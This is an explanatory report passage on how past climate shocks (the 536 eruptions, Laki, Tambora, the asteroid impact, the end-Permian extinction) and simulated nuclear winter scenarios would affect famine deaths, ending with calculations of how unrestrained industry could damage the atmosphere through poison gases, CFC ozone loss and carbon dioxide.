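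The corrected dates also showed that at least two eruptions caused the cold of the mid-sixth century. The first, in 535 or early 536, dimmed the Mediterranean sky for up to 18 months. The second, in 539 or 540, produced up to 10% more haze than Tambora, and the Northern Hemisphere stayed cold until almost 550.

Nobody knows how many people the cold killed. Plague reached the Mediterranean in 541, and historians' estimates of its toll range from a small share of the population to about half. Sigl and colleagues think the cooling may have contributed to the famines and the plague, but they acknowledge that a direct link is hard to prove. In Scandinavia, where grain grew near its northern limit, people abandoned many settlements. Gräslund and Price (2012) infer from empty farms and missing graves that parts of the region may have lost half their population, though some of those people may have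 moved away or died of disease.

### Iceland after Laki

The Laki eruption did most of its damage in Iceland through poison. It released about 120 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, which formed an acid haze that damaged the grass. Ash also deposited fluorine over most of the country, on average about half a gram per square metre. Livestock sickened or starved, and milk yields fell by half or more. Icelanders normally got half their calories from dairy products.

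Iceland's pastors recorded every burial, and many noted the person's age, home and apparent cause of death. Wieners and Hálfdanarson (2024), in *More poison than words can describe*, combined almost 5,000 of these entries with county totals. National deaths did not rise in 1783, the year of the eruption, but peaked around June 1784 and again in March 1785, when food stores were low. About 11,000 people died in 1784 and 1785, compared with about 3,000 in a normal two-year period. That is slightly more than three deaths per 10,000 people a day, well above the modern famine threshold of two.

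The pastors had no medical training, and many in the north did not record causes of death until 1785, but the timing of the deaths helps identify the cause. If polluted air had killed large numbers of people directly, deaths should have risen in the summer of 1783, when the haze was thickest. Wieners and Hálfdanarson conclude that hunger and the diseases that accompany it are enough to explain the deaths in Iceland.

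Livestock losses poorly predicted where people died. Across counties, their correlation with deaths was 0.41 on one measure of mortality and 0.21 on another, and neither was statistically significant. The northeast had already lost animals in two harsh winters before the eruption. Sea ice then hampered fishing, and many farmers lacked the horses, goods or strength to travel west for fish. In the spring of 1784, people in the northeast died at 24 times the normal rate. In the Westfjords, where nobody reported a layer of ash, deaths over the two years were about 2.5 times normal.

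Denmark, which ruled Iceland, sent only enough relief food in 1784 for about two weeks, and none of it arrived before July. The previous winter and spring, Danish merchants had still been able to buy their usual amount of dried fish, one of Iceland's main exports.

The haze also reached Europe. England had nearly 20,000 more deaths than usual in the late summer of 1783 and the following winter, but its harvest did not fail. Researchers disagree about how many of those deaths came from polluted air and how many from heat, cold and infectious disease.

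### The summer of 1816

Tambora released about 3.5 times as much sulfur dioxide as Pinatubo did in 1991, but its peak radiative forcing of about −5 W/m² was only twice as large. Raible, Brönnimann and colleagues explain in *Tambora 1815 as a test case for high impact volcanic eruptions* that a denser cloud forms larger droplets, which fall sooner and reflect less sunlight per tonne. Cooling therefore does not rise in proportion to the sulfur.

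An average cooling of less than one degree was enough to cause regional famines, but farmers in the worst-hit places faced much larger changes. *The year without a summer* (Luterbacher and Pfister, 2015) reports that summer temperatures in western and central Europe were 2 to 4°C below those of 1951–1980. June rainfall was about twice the usual amount from Britain to Switzerland, and grain and potatoes rotted in the fields and barns. In Geneva, afternoons were 3.8°C colder than in comparable years and mornings only 1.8°C colder, mainly because of heavier cloud. Eastern Europe and western Russia had normal or slightly warm summers.

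In New England in 1816, the timing of the frosts mattered more than the average temperature. William Baron's chapter in Harington's *The Year Without a Summer* (1992) reconstructs the year from 74 diaries. In Maine's temperature records, 1816 was only the fourth-coldest year of the period, but it had by far the shortest growing season between 1790 and 1839. Frost killed young maize in June, and in eastern Massachusetts another frost killed the replanted crop before it could ripen. Drought ruined the hay further north, and many sheep and cattle died the next winter for lack of feed.

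Baron describes the maize failure as almost total, while the New England Historical Society's *1816* puts the loss at three-quarters. Yet New England had no mass starvation. The winter grain farmers had sown the previous autumn gave a fair harvest. Families also fished, hunted and gathered wild plants. Merchants shipped in grain from other regions at high prices, and many farmers left for Ohio.

Eastern Switzerland had fewer alternatives because many people there worked in textiles and bought grain from southern Germany. When German rulers banned exports to prevent riots at home, eastern Switzerland suffered famine, while grain-growing districts in the west had only a mild shortage. Luterbacher and Pfister also use prices to trace where food could travel. In 1817 grain prices rose modestly in ports such as London and Hamburg but soared inland, where grain had to come on boats hauled upstream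 from towpaths. Russia's emperor could send grain west because his country's harvest had barely suffered.

Ireland's wheat, oats and potatoes failed during a typhus outbreak that killed more than 40,000 people, according to Smith College. The deaths amounted to less than 1% of Ireland's population. The volcanologists Stephen Self and Ralf Gertisser put the death toll on Sumbawa and neighbouring islands at more than 60,000. Many of them starved after ash buried their fields.

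Several bad years in a row have been much deadlier. In 1740 and 1741, extreme cold followed by drought ruined Ireland's grain, milk and potatoes, and killed 13–20% of its people. Finland lost about a third of its population in the famine of 1695–1697. A family can survive one failed harvest by eating its seed grain and slaughtering its animals, but then has little left for the next year.

### The asteroid and the dark years

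About 66 million years ago, an asteroid roughly ten kilometres wide struck what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. The impact threw dust and sulfur into the atmosphere, and wildfires added soot. Researchers still disagree about which of these did the most harm.

Bardeen and colleagues (2017) simulated 15,000 Tg of soot, about 400 times the 37 Tg in the war scenario that Jehn and colleagues used to study trade. In their simulation, the soot left too little light for photosynthesis for more than a year and cooled the land by an average of 28°C. Senel and colleagues (2023) examined fine rock dust, using particle sizes they had measured in the debris layer at a North Dakota site. In their model, the dust stopped photosynthesis for almost two years, stayed in the air for up to 15 years and lowered the average surface temperature by as much as 15°C. Both teams had to infer the amount of material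 in the sky from what remains in the rocks.

Around three-quarters of species died out in the mass extinction 66 million years ago. On land, almost no animal heavier than about 25 kg survived, apart from some relatives of crocodiles. Small animals need less food and can shelter more easily. Diet also mattered, because animals that ate living plants lost their food at once, while others could live on seeds, insects or dead matter. In eastern Montana, Sheehan and Fastovsky (1992) found that about 90% of freshwater vertebrate species survived, compared with 12% of those on land. Rivers carry dead plant material that can feed animals for some time after plants stop growing.

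Those percentages are of species, and a species can survive even if nearly all of its members die. Today's grain stocks would last about seven months at the survival ration, so a repeat of the impact would kill most people before plants could grow again, unless they had another source of food. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some scholars expect groups of people to survive an impact of this size, while others consider extinction a serious danger.

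### The end-Permian extinction

Gases from underground probably caused the largest known mass extinction, about 252 million years ago. Magma rose through what is now Siberia in a flood basalt eruption, which pours lava over a vast area for hundreds of thousands of years. The magma also baked underground coal, salt and limestone, releasing carbon dioxide, methane and gases that can destroy ozone.

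Wu and colleagues (2021) estimate that carbon dioxide rose from about 430 to 2,500 parts per million within 75,000 years. Tropical seas warmed by roughly 10°C. Warm water holds less oxygen, and cold-blooded animals need more oxygen as they heat up. Penn and colleagues (2018) simulated these effects together and found that the combination could account for more than half of the losses at sea. On land, forests collapsed in many regions, and malformed pollen suggests that plants suffered from acid rain, ultraviolet light or toxic metals.

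More than 80% of marine species disappeared in the end-Permian extinction. Burgess, Bowring and Shen (2014) dated volcanic ash above and below the main extinction layer in China and estimated that the extinction took about 60,000 years, with an uncertainty of 48,000 years. It was much too slow to show how farmers would cope with a sudden change, but it shows that gases can make much of the planet uninhabitable for most species without darkening the sky. Carbon dioxide is now rising by about 2.5 parts per million a year, around 90 times the average end-Permian rate implied by Wu and colleagues' figures, though the end-Permian rise may have included faster bursts that the rocks do not record clearly.

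### Did humans nearly die out?

Geneticists can estimate the size of past populations from DNA, because members of a smaller population tend to share an ancestor fewer generations back. In a population of *N* breeding individuals, two copies of a gene have a 1/(2*N*) chance of descending from the same copy one generation earlier.

Hu and colleagues (2023) applied a new statistical method to the genomes of 3,154 living people. They inferred that humanity's ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for 117,000 years. Assuming 24-year generations, any two lines of descent would have an 85% chance of meeting in a common ancestor during the bottleneck, compared with about 2% in a population of 100,000 over the same period. A bottleneck that severe should therefore leave a strong trace in people's DNA.

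Other researchers have not found the bottleneck. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2025) concluded that the result was probably an artefact of the statistical method, and Cousins and Durvasula (2025) also judged the evidence insufficient. In a commentary published alongside the original study, Ashton and Stringer pointed to fossils and stone tools from several continents in the same period. Even if the bottleneck was real, it may have affected only the ancestors of living people, while other kinds of human lived elsewhere. A population that stayed small for more than 100,000 years is also little evidence of a sudden disaster.

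The other proposed near-extinction followed the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued that a volcanic winter had reduced humanity to a few thousand people. But mud from Lake Malawi in East Africa shows no severe change in vegetation around the layer containing Toba's ash. People occupied Pinnacle Point in South Africa before and after the eruption. People at a site in Ethiopia stayed through a drier period and ate more fish. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it unlikely that Toba came close to wiping out humanity.

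### How far the record applies today

No climate shock in recorded history has killed most of humanity. The epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas are the clearest case of most people dying across several large societies, killing an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. But past climate shocks struck a world very different from today's, and the differences could make a modern disaster either less or more deadly.

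Farmers used to have a much smaller surplus. A medieval farmer might harvest four grains for each one sown and keep one as seed, leaving three to eat. If the harvest fell by 40%, only 1.4 would be left to eat after saving seed, a loss of more than half. With a yield of thirty grains for each one sown, the same 40% fall would reduce the food by about 41%. Modern countries can also divert animal feed to people and ship grain across oceans.

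On the other hand, most people in the past lived close to the land that fed them. New Englanders who lost their maize could eat their own rye. Most people today, like the Swiss textile workers, depend on distant farms and on foreign governments that might block exports. Today's farmers also need fuel and fertilizer from elsewhere. Russia had grain to spare after Tambora, but it might not have if the cold had reached every major farming region.

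Humanity's long survival is weak evidence about these dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year. If the risk were higher, the genus would have had less than about a one in ten chance of lasting two million years. But the risk researcher Seth Baum has pointed out that the estimate leaves out the fragility of modern supply chains. It also covers only extinction, so it would be the same if disasters had repeatedly killed half of humanity.

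## What nuclear winter simulations show about famine

No country with modern farms and supply chains has been through several years of dim, cold weather, so estimates of how it would affect the world's food come from computer simulations, nearly all of nuclear war. Burning cities would release soot, and if enough of it rose into the stratosphere, it would dim sunlight around the world for years, causing what scientists call a nuclear winter.

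### Four decades of research

In 1983 Turco, Sagan and three colleagues studied a 5,000-megaton war between the superpowers. In their main scenario, about 225 Tg of smoke rose from burning cities and forests, and temperatures over the northern continents fell to about −23°C. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reports that only 30% of that smoke was black soot and that the densest haze lasted three or four weeks. In 1985 the US National Research Council estimated cooling of 10 to 20°C.

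Research slowed after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when Robock, Oman and colleagues simulated a much smaller war in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*. In their scenario, India and Pakistan drop 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on each other's cities, using less than 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. In the model, 5 Tg of soot cooled the world by up to 1.25°C, and the cooling lasted about ten years.

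The cooling lasted so long because black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot upward. Rain usually washes smoke out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within about a week. Almost no rain forms in the stratosphere above it, so soot that gets there can stay for years.

The amount left after *t* years is roughly

S(t) = S₀ e^(−t/τ)

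where S₀ is the initial soot load and τ is the time it takes to fall to 37% of that. Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated a τ of 8.7 years, while earlier models had given 4 to 6.5. After ten years, 32% of the soot would remain with the longest of these times and 8% with the shortest.

*Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) compared two climate models of a war assumed to produce 150 Tg of soot. In both, the global average temperature fell by more than 8°C. During the last ice age, 20,000 years ago, the world was about 5°C colder than now.

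### How Xia and colleagues got from soot to food

In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and nine colleagues simulated how soot from a nuclear war would affect people's food supply. Five of their six scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan that put 5 to 47 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. In the sixth, the United States and its allies fight Russia, which produces 150 Tg. The researchers added the soot high in the atmosphere during one week in May instead of simulating the fires.

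A climate model divided the Earth into cells about 210 by 280 kilometres at the equator and calculated temperature, rain and sunlight in each one over 15 simulated years. A crop model used that weather to simulate the growth of maize, rice, soya beans and spring wheat on today's cropland. Planting dates shifted with the temperature, but farmers could not move to new land or switch crops.

| Effect | 5 Tg of soot | 150 Tg of soot |
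|---|---|---|
| Greatest loss of sunlight over cropland | 10 W/m² | 130 W/m² |
| Greatest cooling over cropland | 1.5°C | 14.8°C |
| Loss of plant growth in the ocean | 3% | 37% |
| Loss of crop calories | 7% | About 90% |

At 47 Tg of soot, crop calories fell by 50%. Even a 7% loss would exceed any annual shortfall in the world harvest since FAO's records began in 1961. A loss of 10 W/m² is about 5% of the sunlight that cropland normally receives, and crops in shading trials tolerated that much shade well. Most of the damage at 5 Tg therefore probably comes from the cold. At 150 Tg, crops lose most of their light and temperatures fall by about 15°C. A drop of 3°C would be enough to keep maize from ripening in much of Michigan.

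A fishery model projected that catches of wild sea fish would fall by less than crop harvests, because the ocean cools slowly. This made little difference to the total food supply, since these fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's food calories.

Xia and colleagues then added up the food in each country. They assumed that fruit, vegetables and all other crops failed to the same extent as the four in the model. Livestock declined with their pasture and feed. To remove trade, the researchers multiplied each country's supply of each food by

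domestic production / domestic supply

With no trade between countries, a country that grows half the wheat it uses has half its usual supply, and one that grows twice as much as it uses has double.

Finally, they divided each country's food into survival rations of 1,911 kcal a day, gave them to as many people as possible and left everyone else with nothing. A country with 955 kcal per person a day could feed half its population this way. They made this count for the end of the second year, assuming that people had eaten all stored food during the first.

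The results in the table are based on the 2010 population of the countries studied, which was 6.7 billion. The counts of people without food are for a scenario in which people eat half of the grain normally fed to animals.

| Soot | Weapons used | Change in world food supply if animals eat as usual | Change if people eat half the feed grain | People without food | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
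| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | −8% | +14% | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | −24% | −6% | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | −33% | −17% | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | −42% | −28% | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | −49% | −37% | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | −81% | −77% | 5.3 billion | 80% |

In the simulations, each additional teragram of soot, up to 47 Tg, leaves roughly 40 to 65 million more people without food. Only the largest amount of soot simulated leaves most people without food.

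The soot needed to leave half of humanity without food is somewhere between 47 and 150 Tg. If the number of people without food kept rising as fast as it does between 37 and 47 Tg, it would pass half of humanity at about 66 Tg. A straight line from the 47 Tg result to the 150 Tg result passes half at about 78 Tg. The study simulated no cases between 47 and 150 Tg, so both figures are only estimates.

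### How much depends on sharing

At 5 Tg of soot, the world has more food for people than it did in 2010, because people eat grain that used to go to animals. The 255 million people without food starve because the food is in other countries and trade has stopped. Even with normal harvests, stopping trade would leave about 5% of people, or 350 million, without a survival ration if animals were fed as usual.

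Xia and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the world shared its food equally. At 5 Tg, everyone could stay normally active without households wasting less food. At 16 Tg, halving household waste would be enough, and at 27 Tg everyone could survive if households wasted nothing. At 47 Tg, the world could still feed everyone if people also ate all the feed grain. Under the no-trade assumption, 2.5 billion people would have no food in that scenario, so their survival depends on politics and transport as well as on the harvest.

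Sharing could not prevent most of the deaths at 150 Tg. If people ate half the feed grain and households wasted nothing, the food supply would still be 71% below its 2010 level. That is at most about 820 kcal per person a day, well under the 1,145 kcal the body burns at rest. If everyone got an equal share, nearly everyone would eventually starve. If the food went only to as many people as it could support, at most 43% of the population would survive.

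A calculation from world grain accounts gives a similar threshold. If the grain harvest fell by 72%, the remainder would feed half of humanity at the survival ration. That loss lies between the simulated crop losses at 47 Tg and 150 Tg. Both calculations use the same survival ration and rely on FAO data, but the one from grain accounts doesn't simulate climate or crops.

Losses in individual countries differ greatly from the averages. At 47 Tg, without trade and with people eating half the feed grain, the food supply falls by 89% in Russia, 82% in China and 79% in the United States, but by only 18% in India. France has 11% more food because it keeps what it normally exports. At 150 Tg, France, Russia, China and the United States each lose 99%, and India loses 65%. Australia is an exception even then, because its wheat grows about as well in the cooler weather.

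To save most of the 2.5 billion people who would otherwise starve in the scenario with 47 Tg of soot, countries that still had harvests would have to ship food to countries whose harvests had collapsed, several of which have nuclear weapons. India would have to share its food even though its own supply had fallen by almost a fifth.

### What the simulation leaves out

The study omits many ways people could save themselves, such as growing hardier crops, building greenhouses, making food without sunlight and rationing stored grain into the second year. The model also calculates food needs for the whole population, although the largest war would kill about 360 million people directly.

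Other omissions make the results too optimistic. Farms in the model still have all their fuel, fertilizer and irrigation water, which a war could cut off. The crop model leaves out killing frosts, damage from ultraviolet light and the loss of pollinating insects. It assumes that winter wheat suffers no more than spring wheat, although winter wheat must survive much colder months. In the 5 Tg scenario, it also predicted smaller losses than the average of six other crop models.

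Crop models are least reliable in sudden, severe cold because modellers have mostly studied today's climate or a warmer one. Xia's team used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, and ran each scenario above 5 Tg only once. In Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, Xia stressed the number of simplifications in the study, and Deepak Ray, a food-security researcher who was not on the team, pointed out that national totals don't show which crops grow in which part of a country or what people use them for.

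These gaps matter most for the middle rows of the table. At 27 or 47 Tg, better rationing could save more than a billion people, while a loss of fertilizer could kill as many. At 150 Tg, most farmland outside the tropics produces almost nothing, so hardier wheat or more fertilizer would save few people there.

The regional famines after Tambora offer a rough check on the 5 Tg result. That much soot cools cropland by up to 1.5°C and keeps it cold for years, which is worse than 1816 but not completely different in kind. No recorded harvest grew in conditions close to those at 47 or 150 Tg.

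### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

The amount of soot that a war would put into the stratosphere is the product of several quantities:

soot = number of fires × area of each × fuel burned per unit of area × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that rises high enough

Researchers disagree most about how much fuel would burn and how high the soot would rise. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues simulated both for the war Robock's team had studied, with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons. They work at Los Alamos, a US laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. They modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the smoke above it instead of assuming that the soot rose, and used fuel data from an American suburb.

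The simulated fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, not much less than the 5 Tg in the earlier study, but only 0.20 to 0.24 Tg, about 6%, rose above 12 kilometres. Rain soon removed most of the rest. The effect on the climate was small, and the researchers concluded that such a war was highly unlikely to cause significant global cooling.

Robock and colleagues objected that the simulated fires had too little fuel, that the winds were too strong, that the simulation was too short, and that it left out the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud, which helps smoke rise. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner's team reported more simulations with different amounts of fuel. They argued that their surface wind of 2.4 metres per second was low enough for a firestorm, a fire so intense that it draws in air from all sides and sends up a single column of smoke. They accepted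 that the effect of cloud heat needed more work.

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, found that the effect on climate depended on how much fuel burned. Its model included the effects of moisture. When the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the soot stayed low and did not affect the global climate. When 100 fires each burned 16 grams per square centimetre, as in large urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

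More fuel makes more soot and lifts it higher. If each of the 100 fires burned 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima, they would consume 13 Tg of fuel at the lower density and 208 Tg at the higher one. To produce 5 Tg of soot, 2.4% of the 208 Tg would have to become soot. At the same percentage, the 13 Tg would produce only 0.3 Tg of soot, and nearly all of that would stay low in the atmosphere.

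Population density helps explain the difference. Toon and colleagues, who calculated the smoke for the 2007 study, assumed about 11 tonnes of fuel per person. At that rate, 16 grams per square centimetre corresponds to a dense city of about 14,500 people per square kilometre, and 1 gram to a sparse suburb of about 900. The fuel estimate may be too high for cities built mainly of concrete. But a suburb is a poor model for the centre of a large Indian or Pakistani city, so the Los Alamos result is weak evidence about a war in which both sides aim at city centres.

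Real fires support parts of both arguments. Smoke from the 1943 Hamburg firestorm rose an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres. But a nuclear explosion over a city does not always cause a firestorm. The Nagasaki bomb started a fire only a quarter the size of Hiroshima's, possibly because there was less fuel and hills shielded part of the city.

Satellites have also tracked smoke that rose because it absorbed sunlight. Between January and March 2020, smoke from the Australian wildfires climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres. In the chapter on smoke plumes, the National Academies estimated that about 28% of the smoke particles from those fires reached the stratosphere, with an uncertainty almost as large as the estimate. Only about 2.5% of that smoke was black soot. Some simulations of nuclear war assume the smoke would be pure soot, which would rise faster and stay up longer.

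In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Andrew Ross (2025) writes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from policies that a risk of nuclear winter would undermine, and acknowledges that the civilian scientists also have political aims. These interests may affect which fires each group chooses to simulate. But they cannot explain Wagman's results, in which a weapons laboratory found cooling when it assumed enough fuel.

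### The 2025 review and the UN panel

The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the subject. Their committee examined each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, but ran no simulations and did not estimate deaths. In the final chapter of its report, the committee called the ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust", but found that much less is known about how wars would unfold, how cities burn and how ecosystems and societies would respond. The uncertainty grows with every step, so it is greatest for famine.

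The committee also proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and recommended a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities (National Academies summary). The largest scenario uses less than half of the 4,400 weapons in Xia's. If each weapon produced as much soot as in Xia's scenario, 2,000 would produce about 68 Tg, close to the level at which half of humanity would go without food if trade stopped. The amount of soot could be far lower if many of the targets were missile silos and airfields with little to burn.

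Researchers were still debating these questions in 2026. In June, Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, held a workshop that discussed simulations with more cooling than the last ice age, as well as damage to fish stocks and supply chains (Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026)). In October, Brian Toon, who has studied nuclear winter since 1983, lectured at Stanford. The lecture announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), describes estimates of deaths ranging from none to everyone on Earth. It attributes up to ten times as many deaths to environmental damage and social breakdown as to the explosions, but calls the environmental share difficult to predict.

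The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024 and expects its report in 2027 (UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The panel has 21 members. The last UN study of this breadth dates from 1988 (the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*).

### What the dispute is about

The chance that a nuclear war would kill most people through famine depends on two separate questions:

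P(most people die) = Σ P(soot load = s) × P(most people die | soot load = s)

The sum covers every possible soot load. Los Alamos and its critics disagree almost entirely about the first factor, the chance that a war produces a given amount of soot in the stratosphere, while Xia's study is about the second factor.

Besides modelling the fires, the Los Alamos researchers ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed about 9 to 13 kilometres up, as earlier studies had done. Temperatures fell by up to 2°C and the effects were similar to those in the earlier work, so the two sides roughly agreed about what soot does to the climate once it is high enough.

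If Reisner's team is right, a regional nuclear war is much less likely to cause a worldwide famine. But a loss of 130 W/m² of sunlight and a cooling of 15°C would still ruin most of the world's harvests. The claim about industrial expansion depends only on results about how such changes affect harvests, together with separate evidence that industry could cause changes as large.

The two factors overlap on one point, how long the soot stays up. A famine that ends after four years would kill fewer people than one that lasts ten, particularly where governments can stretch supplies. The second factor also has serious uncertainties, because it depends on how governments behave and on crop models that nobody has tested in such conditions.

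### When the sky does not clear

Soot from a nuclear war gradually falls out of the atmosphere, so survival plans can aim to get people through about ten bad years, with the worst at the beginning. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the research, reports that temperatures would be lowest two to three years after the war. Mines, factories and power plants, by contrast, could keep disturbing the environment for as long as they ran.

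The same decay equation shows how a continuing source would behave. If something added E teragrams of soot to the stratosphere every year, the load would level off at

S = E × τ

Adding 5.4 Tg of soot a year would hold the load at 47 Tg indefinitely if the soot's average lifetime (τ) were 8.7 years, as in Mills, or about 12 Tg a year if it were four years. Smoke from ordinary chimneys stays low and washes out within days, so industry would have to get soot into the stratosphere some other way, or darken or cool the surface by different means.

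A constant disturbance might kill no more people each year than a temporary one. Xia and colleagues compare one year's food production with one year's needs, so equal sharing at a steady 47 Tg could in principle feed everyone year after year. Farmers would also have time to breed hardier crops and clear land in warmer places. But rationing would be permanent, and exporters would have to keep giving up food that their own people wanted. A single poor harvest could also be disastrous, because there would be almost no surplus for rebuilding stocks.

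A growing disturbance would leave much less time. Going from the effects of 5 Tg to those of 150 Tg takes a thirtyfold increase, or about five doublings, but starting from 47 Tg, where perfect sharing still feeds everyone, it takes only 1.7. If the disturbance grew in step with an industry that doubled every year, people would have about 20 months between 47 and 150 Tg, or about 17 years if it doubled every ten years.

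The table applies most directly to causes that make the world darker and colder, such as dust or a screen that blocked sunlight. For those causes, the temperatures and light levels in the table are a better guide than the soot loads, because different particles block different amounts of light per tonne. The table is a poor guide to warming, which harms crops in different ways and regions.

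## Calculations of what unrestrained industry would do to the air

Ordinary industry puts little soot into the stratosphere, but it releases billions of tonnes of gas and dust near the ground every year. Scientists can calculate how much it would take to make the air toxic, destroy the ozone layer, overheat the planet or use up the oxygen. The amounts differ enormously, so some of these changes could come early in an industrial expansion and others only near its end.

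### Diluting a poison

In *The Mass of the Atmosphere*, Trenberth and Smith used surface air pressure to calculate that the atmosphere weighs 5.148 × 10¹⁸ kg, or about 5.1 million billion tonnes. One part per million of that mass is about 5.1 billion tonnes, more than half the weight of the coal mined in a year.

If a gas kills people at 100 parts per million, raising the whole atmosphere to that level would take about 515 billion tonnes of it, more than a thousand times the world's annual output of plastic. Much smaller amounts can kill people near the source, where the gas is still concentrated. In 1984, about 40 tonnes of gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people. That gas would have made up less than one part in a hundred trillion of the atmosphere if it had spread evenly through it.

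Most toxic gases also break down or wash out of the air. Engines, fires and reactions in the air add about 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon monoxide a year. The air still contains only about 0.1 parts per million, because other reactions turn the gas into carbon dioxide within about two months. If the hypothetical poison also lasted about two months, industry would have to release about 3,100 billion tonnes a year to keep 515 billion tonnes in the air.

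Some gases can do worldwide harm at concentrations far too low to poison anyone. They either destroy the ozone layer or trap heat.

### If nobody had restricted CFCs

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that damages skin, eyes and plants. The whole ozone layer weighs only about 3.4 billion tonnes. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine when they break down in the stratosphere. The chlorine isn't used up when it reacts with ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

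*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3% a year from 1974. That rate was cautious, since CFC production had been growing by 12 to 17% a year until then. Production takes 91 years to grow fifteenfold at 3% a year, but only about 19 years at 15%.

In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980. Shortly before 2040, the global average fell below the level that scientists use to mark the edge of the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2065, 67% of the ozone was gone. At noon on a clear midsummer day in the northern mid-latitudes, the UV index approached 15 in 2040 and passed 30 in 2065. The World Health Organization classes 11 or higher as extreme. Fair skin would burn in five minutes, down from about 15.

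Ozone fell roughly in proportion to the rise in chlorine and bromine, but Newman and colleagues found one abrupt collapse in the lower stratosphere over the tropics, where ozone declined slowly until about 2052 and then almost disappeared within six years. Stronger upward winds had cooled the air until reactions normally confined to the polar ozone holes could take place there. With less ozone to absorb sunlight, the air cooled further, which sped up the loss. A simpler model produced the same collapse. Neither result has been tested directly, since chlorine has never come close to these levels, but the main model reproduces observed ozone changes fairly well.

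Ultraviolet light this strong would cause many more skin cancers and cataracts, but people could cover up or stay indoors, while crops would remain exposed. In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) used the same 3% growth rate to estimate the effect on plants. In their projection, ultraviolet light at the wavelengths that harm plants doubled by about 2050 and reached 4.5 times its earlier level by 2100. Based on experiments, they assumed that each 10% increase reduced the carbon plants take in by 3%.

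In a simulation without the ban on CFCs, the world's plants were adding only 12 billion tonnes of carbon a year through growth by 2080–2099, compared with 77 billion in a simulation with the ban. The world was also 2.5°C warmer without the ban. CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, caused 1.7°C of that difference. The other 0.8°C came from carbon dioxide that the damaged plants and the soils no longer stored.

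A fall from 77 to 12 is a loss of 84%. If harvests fell as much, a year's grain would be well short of what half of humanity needs to stay alive. But Young and colleagues did not simulate crops, and they acknowledge that little is known about how plants respond or adapt to such strong ultraviolet light. Applied as a straight line, their 3% rule would stop growth entirely at about 4.3 times the normal ultraviolet level, which may be extrapolating too far from the experiments.

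When they also ran the model with a tenth of the assumed damage, plant growth still fell to 35 billion tonnes, mainly because plants that grow less have fewer leaves and so grow even less in later years. That feedback should be weaker on farms, where most crops are grown from new seed every year. The study is therefore evidence that losing most of the ozone layer would badly damage vegetation, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many people would starve.

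The amount of material involved is small. Manufacturers made a little over 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1974. If production had grown 3% a year, they would have made about 370 million tonnes in total by 2065, which is less than the amount of plastic the world now makes in a year. If production had doubled every year, they would have reached that total in about nine years.

The damage would come later, though. Newman's team assumed that air takes six years on average to reach the upper stratosphere. In that time, an industry that doubles every year grows 64-fold, so it could release enough to destroy most of the ozone layer before anyone measured a serious loss. Young and colleagues think crop damage would probably have led people to act before the worst of their scenario. That is plausible if production grows by 3% a year, but much less so if it doubles every year.

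### Carbon dioxide and stronger greenhouse gases

The usual formula for the radiative forcing of carbon dioxide, which Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published in 1998, is

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

where C₀ is the original concentration, C is the new one, and the result is in watts per square metre. For a fourfold rise, ln 4 is 1.386 and the forcing is 7.4 W/m². Each doubling adds 3.7 W/m². With the UN climate panel's range of 2.5 to 4°C per doubling, a fourfold rise would eventually warm the world by 5 to 8°C.

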